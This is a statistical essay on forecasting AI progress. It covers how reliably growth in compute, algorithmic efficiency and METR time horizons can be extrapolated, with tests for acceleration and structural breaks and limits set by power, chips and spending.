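Prices do not fall at a constant rate either. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance fell 75x a year at first but only 4.7x a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Extending the average rate of 13x a year for ten years gives a price decline of 11 orders of magnitude for a fixed level of performance. At 4.7x a year, the decline would be 6.7 orders of magnitude, and the rate might slow further.

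Algorithmic progress may depend on research effort instead of time. In a common model, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, where r measures the returns to research. The logarithmic growth rate of efficiency is then r times that of cumulative effort. Suppose cumulative effort doubles every year and efficiency grows 2.7x a year, so that r is about 1.43. If growth in cumulative effort slowed to 1.3x a year, efficiency would grow only about 1.5x a year, but a projection with a constant rate a would still show 2.7x.

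Estimating r requires a record of research effort, but the inputs are poorly measured. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, one recent study's figure for growth in software researchers, 110% a year, comes from calibrating a model, not from counting researchers. Research staff, compute for experiments, spending on data and the size of training runs have also risen together, so adding them to the regression makes the collinearity worse. If AI systems take over more of the research, past growth in staff will be an even poorer guide to effort.

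Of the five long-run parameters, only the drift can be estimated for algorithmic progress, and only roughly. Epoch AI's 80% range of 2x to 50x a year implies gains of 3 to 17 orders of magnitude over a decade. Capability growth can be estimated more precisely as long as compute stays on its trend, because higher estimates of a come with lower estimates of k. Without a yearly series, nobody can calculate the size of the shocks or the persistence of growth. The usual model assumes zero curvature, and the one test for structural breaks was underpowered. None of these estimates contains information about a ceiling.

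## Whether the data can show that growth is accelerating

Most models of compute and algorithmic progress assume a constant growth rate, but some of the most influential AI forecasts assume that growth will keep speeding up. The best-known evidence for acceleration is the fall in METR's doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months, although part of that fall comes from a change in the tasks METR used. Even if the whole fall were real, seven years of data contain much less information about changes in a growth rate than about the rate itself.

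### Why curvature is harder to estimate than drift

A simple check for curvature compares average growth in the two halves of a record. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon follows a random walk with drift, with yearly shocks of standard deviation s.

1. Each half covers T/2 years, so its average growth has a variance of s²/(T/2), or 2s²/T.
2. The two halves contain different shocks, so their variances add up. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 4s²/T.
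3. The standard error of the difference is therefore 2s/√T, twice the standard error of the drift estimated from the whole record.

A seven-month doubling time is 1.7 doublings a year, and a 3.6-month one is 3.3. If these were the growth rates in the two halves of a seven-year record, they would differ by 1.6 doublings a year. With s equal to one doubling, or 0.3 orders of magnitude as in the earlier examples, the standard error of that difference is 2/√7, or 0.76. The difference is therefore about 2 times its standard error, while the drift is between 6 and 7 times its own.

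With these numbers, a standard test at the 5% level would detect a real change of this size only 57% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 12 years of data.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumed shocks. It would be about 4 if s were half as large, and nearly 7 if shocks didn't accumulate and the only errors were independent noise of 0.15 orders of magnitude in each of 17 scores. The evidence for acceleration is therefore borderline if shocks last and overwhelming if they don't, and seven years of data also can't establish whether they last.

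Curvature also makes a long forecast much less certain. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the yearly growth rates and extends it. Average growth over the next h years is the height of that line at the middle of the forecast period, which is (T + h)/2 years after the middle of the record. The error in this average has a variance of

(s²/T) × [1 + 3(1 + h/T)²]

If the growth rate were constant, the variance would be only s²/T. The table gives the standard error of a ten-year forecast in orders of magnitude, assuming s = 0.3 and including future shocks.

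| Span in years (T) | Constant growth rate | Estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 68 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

An economist with 68 years of data can fit a model that allows growth to speed up or slow down without losing much precision. With seven years of data, the 90% interval from such a model extends about eight orders of magnitude on either side of the forecast.

### Choosing the break date after seeing the data

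The calculation above assumes the analyst chose the midpoint before looking at the data. In practice, analysts usually see a bend in a chart and then compare growth before and after it. A random walk with constant drift also bends by chance, and an analyst will notice the most striking bend.

Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated how much stronger the evidence for a break has to be when its date isn't known in advance. If the break could fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the record, the largest ratio of the estimated change to its standard error, across all possible dates, has to exceed about 3, instead of the usual 1.96, to keep false alarms at 5% in large samples.

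Evidence of acceleration is stronger when there is a reason outside the data for the date of the change. Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration split AI models by whether they were reasoning models, rather than at a date picked from the chart. It compared eight curves by how well each predicted the performance of models released up to six months after the data used to fit it. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of the other models.

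On a fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives an AI only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on that setting. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the trend might not have shown up.

Epoch AI's method deals with part of the problem, although people already knew that reasoning models had done well when Epoch AI chose the split. The study is good evidence that growth on the first three measures was faster after 2024. It is poor evidence about the next decade, because several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well six months ahead, and curves that nearly agree after six months can differ by many orders of magnitude after ten years. Epoch AI also could not determine a precise growth rate.

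The faster growth might also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes it largely to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their compute, but not once it used a large share. The essay therefore forecast a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of that slowdown so far. Even if growth does slow, two years of doublings every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

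### Four curves through the same time horizons

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted several trend shapes to METR's version 1.1 data with an item-response model. Educational researchers use such models to analyse exams whose questions vary in difficulty. In this model, as in the ECI, an AI's success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty, and on how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones.

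Moss estimated the abilities, the difficulties and the trend together, whereas METR fits the trend last. METR also assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard, while Moss modeled difficulty as rising with the logarithm of task length, with a random amount added for each task.

Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time:

- a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially
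- a quadratic curve, which makes it grow faster than exponentially
- a power law, which can be slower or faster than exponential
- a saturating S-curve, which levels off

All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. But their forecasts were very different. The table gives the crossing dates at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

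| Trend in ability | One-month time horizon | 125-year time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

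Each interval assumes that the fitted shape is correct. The straight line's interval excludes every date before June 2031 for the 125-year threshold, including the central estimates from the quadratic curve and the power law. A forecaster who doesn't know which shape is correct needs an interval that allows for all of them, and for the possibility that the time horizon never reaches the threshold.

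The power law's estimated exponent gave a hint of faster-than-exponential growth. Moss concluded that, within this model, the data do not support slower growth. But the saturating curve, which implies that growth will soon stop, fitted just as well, so the hint depends on which family of curves the analyst considers.

Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior (the range of dates that seemed plausible beforehand), so the data contained almost no information about whether or when such a singularity would happen.

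A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the curves would probably fit the older models badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a power law just above it would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four fits became even closer, within about three points of one another, but the older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve could follow well. Moss preferred to use only the newer data.

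More years of data would help measure curvature, as the formulas above show, but only if the same curve applies throughout. If the growth rate rose abruptly once, around 2024, a smooth curve fitted to the whole record would forecast continuing acceleration because of that single change.

Moss says the intervals are also too narrow because they treat the human task times as exact. A statistician who works with METR added that the random differences in difficulty in Moss's model include errors in the times that METR had only estimated. This matters most at 80% success, where Moss found that time horizons were about ten times shorter for a random task than for one of typical difficulty. With a straight-line trend, using a random task instead of a typical one delays the date when the 80% horizon reaches 125 years from December 2032 to August 2034. With the quadratic trend, the delay is only ten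 months.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reaches a similar conclusion about the usual 50% time horizon but not about a different measure. It compares an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one using Akaike weights, which divide a total of 1 between competing models after penalizing extra parameters. The exponential curve got 0.55 and the hyperbolic curve 0.45, which is close to a tie.

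The essay then redefined the time horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR hired. On that measure, the hyperbolic curve got 0.99. The results were sensitive to which AIs the analysis included, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The same test results can therefore be strong evidence of acceleration or almost none, depending on how an analyst turns them into a time horizon.

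### How much easier each doubling gets

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, models acceleration with a single parameter, d. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as much progress as the one before, so growth is exponential if d is 1 and faster than exponential if d is below 1.

Suppose a doubling currently takes τ months and the inputs to AI progress grow steadily. The next doublings take τd months, then τd², and so on. If d is below 1, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

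τ + τd + τd² + … = τ/(1 − d)

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before. With a d of 0.92, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. With a d of 0.85, this happens after about 27 months. With a d of 1, the time horizon grows about 5,800-fold in 50 months and remains finite.

In an earlier version of the full model, with default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moved the forecast date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match the *AI 2027* scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034. METR observes in a note on the limits of its time horizons that changing d can move the forecast arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

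METR's record is too short to distinguish a d of 0.92 from a d of 1. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the measured time horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months. If d was 1, every doubling took about 4.5 months. If d was 0.92, the doublings shortened from 5.9 months to about 3.4. Growth would then be 0.8 doublings a year faster in the second half of the period than in the first, but with s at one doubling, the standard error of that difference is 1.2 doublings a year.

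The case for a d below 1 is therefore mainly theoretical. If an AI could one day do every task people can do, however long, with more than 80% reliability, its 80% time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point growth would have to be faster than exponential. The METR note calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how much faster growth will be.

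One objection is that long tasks give an AI more chances to make a mistake. If it has even a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable error in each hour of work, it completes a 693-hour task only half the time, so its time horizon stays finite however capable it is otherwise. Each doubling of the time horizon then requires halving the error rate, and the next halving may not be easier than the last.

People also become less reliable on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extrapolates METR's human results to one-month tasks and estimates a success rate of about 3%. An AI could therefore match METR's human testers at every task length without having an infinite 50% time horizon. METR considers those human results unreliable because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so the 3% is probably too low.

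Even if the theoretical argument is right, it doesn't predict when growth will accelerate. Growth could remain exponential throughout the existing record and accelerate later, so a lack of acceleration to date would not refute the argument.

### The evidence of late 2026

Claims of acceleration often rest on a few months of data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined the releases of early 2026 and found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend but well within the confidence interval. If s is one doubling, an annual growth rate measured over three months has a standard error of two doublings a year, which is larger than the growth rate of the seven-month trend.

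METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that a small team spent at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

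The main public evidence of acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 in other analyses of the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

This compares one year of growth with the previous 19 months. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. Suppose a typical yearly shock is five points, which equaled roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched. The difference of 14 points then has a standard error of 6.4. The difference is again about two standard errors, and the analysts again chose the date after seeing the data. The size of the shocks is an assumption, but AECI alone is probably not conclusive.

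It is also unclear whether the growth rate changed or the level jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no change in the growth rate. Unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, and adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

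A jump and a smaller change in slope can still occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and finds that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. A jump and a steeper slope lead to very different ten-year forecasts, because a jump adds the same amount at every later date, while a steeper slope adds more over time.

METR also tried to identify the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate. METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

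A rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier did not double its pace twice. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because large-scale reasoning training arrived there a year later. That would produce the same slope as AI assistance but give less reason to expect further acceleration.

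We can test the AI explanation by asking how productive researchers would have to be. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must more than double for overall progress to double. If compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year and algorithms normally improve by a, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of 2 + g/a. Compute grows 5x a year, so the factor is 2.7 if algorithms normally improve 10x a year and 3.5 if they improve 3x.

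Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally to research, so the necessary increase in effective labour is the square of that factor, or between 7 and 12. Cotra's own estimate starts at 4 to 9 and rises to about 10 after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is consistent with this, but people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

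Data from OpenAI may be evidence against METR's estimate. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. This doesn't refute the estimate, because a shortage of compute could limit the number of experiments while AI made each one more useful, but it does show that heavy use of AI is not a measure of faster progress.

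On November 10, the AI Futures Project published a major revision of its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect AI to become able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

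The revision uses several methods, but they provide limited independent support because they mostly extend the same year or so of data, largely from one company. Extrapolating the quality of AI research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027, but this method depends directly on METR's estimate. Applying METR's 80% share to its full range of 1.3 to 3, on a logarithmic scale, would give an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4.

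An event that had less than a 4% chance under a model can also be a sign that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues examine possible reasons but reach no firm conclusion. Their revised forecasts might be right, but the new data test them only as far as late 2026, and most of the predicted acceleration comes after that.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration requires each gain in capability to produce enough extra research to make the next gain come faster, even without more compute. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still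 become a bottleneck later.

Google DeepMind's evidence differs from Anthropic's. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

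A steady index is better evidence against a large speed-up than against a small one. If the index had shocks like those assumed for AECI, a year of growth at 1.3 times the old rate would differ from no change by less than one standard error. The attribution to compute is also a company's judgement about a single model rather than a measurement of cause.

By the end of November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was emphasising a different cause. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements are compatible if AI assistance had replaced other sources of growth, or had sped up releases without changing the trend in capability. If it had instead begun to raise the growth rate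 that autumn, the index would need several more years of data to show this clearly.

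## Structural breaks and limits to growth

Most of the estimates so far assume that one growth rate, or one smooth curve, applies to a whole record. A single lasting change in growth can make temporary shocks look permanent. The opposite error is also common, in which permanent shocks make a series appear to contain breaks that never happened.

### Breaks and unit roots

In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) studied series that return to a trend line whose level or slope changes once. The standard tests cannot reject a unit root in such a series, even with more data.

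Suppose log compute grows by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year in the first half of a 16-year record and by 0.5 in the second half, with no shocks. If an analyst fits one line through all 16 points, the series starts half an order of magnitude below the line, rises to half an order above it in the middle and ends below it again. Regressing each year's distance from the line on the previous year's gives a coefficient ρ of 0.90. This is close to a unit root, which would normally imply that shocks have lasting effects, even though this series contains no shocks.

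Perron then repeated the tests on 14 long US series, allowing for a one-time change at the crash of 1929, and could reject a unit root in 11 of them. He could also reject one in postwar output after allowing for a change of slope at the 1973 oil price shock. On this reading, only those two events had lasting effects.

In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected that Perron treated the break dates as known in advance, although anyone who chooses 1929 already knows what happened that year. Perron's conclusion depends on treating the crash and the oil shock as coming from outside the process.

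Even if Perron was right about the past, a forecaster can't simply draw a narrow interval around the latest trend line. If events like 1929 arrive at random, they are also permanent shocks, though rare and large ones.

Mistaking a break for a unit root can help a forecast. Demetrescu and Hassler (2013), in *(When) Do Long Autoregressions Account for Changes in Parameters?*, studied regressions of a series on many of its own past values. If the analyst ignores a shift in the series' average, the coefficients add up to nearly 1, as they would with a unit root, and the forecast follows the new average. But this result is for one-step forecasts from large samples, and it fails if the series' persistence also changes.

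It is also easy to see a break in a graph where there is none. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that an analyst who looks for a break in a series with a unit root and no break can find one near the middle of the record. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) found that a standard criterion for counting breaks also finds too many in such series. Nunes and his colleagues regard that criterion as a stand-in for looking at a graph. The apparent slowdown in training compute around 2018 is close to the middle of the record since 2010, so a random walk could produce a break like it.

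### How much old data to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding the data from before a break can make forecasts worse. The older data bias the estimate towards a growth rate that no longer applies, but they also reduce its variance.

The trade-off is easy to work out for a random walk with drift. Suppose yearly shocks have standard deviation s and the drift changed by δ, with v₁ years of data before the change and v₂ years after it.

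1. Average growth since the break has no bias and a variance of s²/v₂.
2. Average growth over the whole record has a bias of δv₁/(v₁ + v₂) and a variance of s²/(v₁ + v₂).
3. Adding the squared bias to the variance, the whole record gives the smaller expected squared error if

δ² < s²(1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two averages. Keeping all the old data is therefore better than discarding it if the true break is smaller than one standard error of the measured break.

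For record training runs, the measured fall in growth after 2017 (0.12 orders of magnitude a year) is smaller than its standard error. If the true fall was about that size, the full history is at least as good a guide as its later half.

Suppose METR's time horizons doubled every seven months for five years and then every 3.6 months for three. The drift rose by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year. If the standard deviation of annual growth, s, is 0.3, the standard error of that change is only 0.22, so the forecaster should drop the older data. Estimating the drift from the remaining three years alone adds a standard error of 1.7 orders of magnitude to a ten-year forecast, but keeping all eight years would bias the forecast by 3.1.

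In practice, nobody knows δ. Pesaran and Timmermann note that analysts usually estimate the size and date of a break poorly. They suggest choosing the window that has forecast best in the past, or averaging forecasts from several windows. The first method needs past forecasts to score, and AI has almost none that look ten years ahead. Averaging is possible, and giving equal weight to METR's January estimates for models since 2019, 2023 and 2024 produces growth of 7.5x a year, although the three rates range from 3.6x to 17x.

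Estimates of growth in chip supply also depend on the choice of window. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3x growth a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Epoch AI's later figure, for computing power sold each quarter since 2024, is 2.5x a year, below that interval. The earlier window includes the surge of 2023, but the two figures may also measure slightly different things. Extrapolated over ten years, the two rates give results that differ by 1.2 orders of magnitude.

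### How often AI trends break

Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no new break occurs in the period they forecast. That assumption is reasonable for a forecast one step ahead but not for one that covers a decade.

Estimating how often breaks occur requires counting past breaks, and the count is an assumption. Suppose AI trends have broken twice in the 16 years since 2010, once when growth in training compute slowed around 2018 and once when capability began improving faster with the reasoning models of 2024. Both breaks are disputable, and they come from different data series.

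If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the number in 16 years follows a Poisson distribution with mean 16λ, and the chance of no breaks in the next ten years is exp(−10λ). The table gives the range of rates compatible with different counts.

| Breaks assumed in 16 years | 95% range for λ, breaks a year | Chance of no break in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 to 0.35 | 98% to 3% |
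| 2 | 0.015 to 0.45 | 86% to 1% |
| 4 | 0.07 to 0.64 | 51% to 0.2% |

If we assume two structural breaks, the historical record is compatible with almost any forecast for the coming decade. Assuming a different number of breaks shifts the range of plausible forecasts but doesn't narrow it enough to be useful.

The break rate λ also affects the width of a forecast interval. If each break changes the drift by a typical amount δ, up or down, future breaks add a variance of about λδ²h³/3 to a forecast h years ahead. A δ of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would turn annual growth of 4.5x into 2.8x or 7.1x. With that δ, breaks contribute 0.4 orders of magnitude to the standard error of a ten-year forecast at the lowest rate for two breaks, and 2.4 at the highest. Ordinary future shocks of 0.3 a year contribute 0.95, so breaks could add little to the uncertainty or account for most of it.

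### A trend's age as a guide to its future

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* answers people who dismiss AI forecasts because every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve (a sigmoid). The essay accepts this but argues that it does not tell anyone when the flattening will come. Its examples of mistimed predictions are United Nations projections that birth rates were about to stop falling, official forecasts that solar installation was about to level off, and a Wharton team's analysis of METR's time horizons, whose flattening curve did not fit the next model released.

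The best guide is an understanding of whatever drives the trend. Where that is missing, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, which says that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the trend is T years old,

chance of lasting at least h more years = T/(T + h)

Dating the current era of AI from 2019 makes it seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 22%.

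The formula follows from the same model of random breaks. Suppose the break rate λ is constant but unknown, with every order of magnitude equally likely beforehand, and the only evidence is one break that started the trend T years ago. The chance of no break in the next h years is exp(−λh), and averaging this over the posterior distribution of λ gives T/(T + h). With two breaks in 16 years, the same reasoning gives a (16/26)², or 38%, chance of ten more years without a break.

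The median remaining life equals the trend's age, but the mean is infinite because the formula leaves a substantial chance of very long lives.

The rule also depends heavily on who decides when the trend began.

| Trend | Start | Age in years | Chance of ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows at some exponential rate | 1959 | 67 | 87% |
| Training compute grows at its deep learning rate | 2010 | 16 | 62% |
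| AI improves as it has since the first GPT, as the essay dates it | 2017 | 9 | 47% |
| AI improves as it has in the "scaling era" | 2019 | 7 | 41% |
| Capability grows at its recent, faster rate | mid-2024 | 2.5 | 20% |

These figures are consistent, because a fast trend can end while a slower one continues. But a forecaster has to use the row that matches the growth rate in the forecast. For example, the 62% for compute since 2010 doesn't apply to a forecast that extrapolates the 3.6-month doubling time.

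The rule gives a trend an even chance of doubling its current age. This assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, but people start writing about a trend once it has become striking. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling in training compute was about five years old when the company's analysis appeared in 2018. The rule gave it an even chance of surviving until about 2023, but it had already stopped. This is only one case, and the essay has only three, which its author picked as memorable examples of people wrongly predicting a slowdown. A fair test would list trends before anyone knew how they ended and check whether about half doubled their age.

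The essay puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must either explain their model of AI progress or accept the rule. This seems right for a forecast two years ahead. For a forecast ten years ahead, the rule counts against anyone who expects the trend to continue unchanged, because it puts the chance of that below one half when the forecast period is longer than the trend's history. The remaining probability includes an acceleration as well as a slowdown, since either would end the trend.

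### Power, chips and data

Some breaks can be foreseen because growth uses up a limited resource. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that four constraints would allow training runs of up to about 2×10^29 operations by 2030, roughly the size that growth of 4x a year would produce.

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run, operations |
|---|---|---|
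| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays within each training step | – | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on the growth of training runs, followed by chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts, and a run of 2×10^29 operations would be about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or about 6 gigawatts.

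Later figures are broadly in line with this. Working with the research institute EPRI, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and developers can now build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still concluded that growth in all the main inputs would probably continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons growth might depart from trend.

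But the trend these studies found feasible is slower than the one forecasters now extrapolate. Compute has to grow only 3.0x a year from Grok 4 in July 2025 to reach 2×10^29 operations by the end of 2030. At 5x a year it would reach 3.5×10^30, above the highest 2024 estimate for power. Those estimates were deliberately conservative, and undisclosed runs may already be larger than Grok 4's. Still, a forecaster can't cite the 2024 study to support 5x growth through 2030.

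The supply of training data is harder to estimate, since developers can add images, video and text written by other models. *Slowdown After 2028* takes the pessimistic view that natural text will run out at about the time compute growth slows. It expects compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that matching the progress made in the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. This forecast depends on the assumption that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities a model already has, which the essay treats as uncertain.

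### Spending as a share of the economy

The 2024 study did not consider whether anyone would pay for such runs, and money now looks like the firmest limit on growth over a decade. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five large technology companies' combined capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year.

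The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the industry's total for a while if they take a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

After that, growth of 4x a year would require total spending to grow about 2.7x a year, even with chips improving by 1.49x a year. Starting from 1% of world output, spending would exceed all of it in under five years. If spending instead grew 70% a year, as large companies' capital spending recently has, that would take less than nine years. Unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster, spending growth has to slow within the ten-year forecast period.

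A rough budget shows how much growth in the largest training run could remain. The shares in it are assumptions, and fairly generous ones.

| Source of growth over ten years | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year | 1.7 |
| AI spending rises from 1% to 10% of world output | 1.0 |
| The leading developer's share of AI compute rises from 12% to 50% | 0.6 |
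| The largest run's share of that developer's compute rises from 10% to 50% | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Ordinary economic growth and the accumulation of older chips might add another half an order of magnitude. The total would then be close to the bottom of the 90% interval from the slow averages of the compute record, which runs from 4.3 to 9.0 orders of magnitude. Most of that interval is therefore hard to reach without an economic transformation. Growth of 5x a year, for example, would require 7.0.

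Compute growth could also slow before the money runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, but building a large data centre takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors in larger projects therefore wait longer to see returns before committing more. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

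Spending has not slowed so far. The forecast of a slowdown started from growth of 2.2x a year at OpenAI. The company's president has since testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. The forecast has not been fully tested, though, because the longest lead times are still ahead.

### A model of slower compute growth

Whether slower compute growth would slow capability in proportion is a separate matter. Whitfill and colleagues derive an answer from two equations:

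Y = F(AC), and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures the returns to experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

1. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. It can be steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E.
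2. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises the time horizon by γ%, the time horizon grows γ times as fast as A and C combined.
3. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's total research compute, time-horizon growth equals γ(1 + λ/β) times the growth in that total.

The multiplier is about 0.9, based on the paper's estimate of 0.45 for γ and a figure of 0.95 for λ/β from other work. Halving compute growth would also halve growth in the time horizon, or reduce it by about 45% if human researchers are included.

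The model requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in compute. A common slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and two families are not much evidence.

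The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, which include a slowdown from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation implies.

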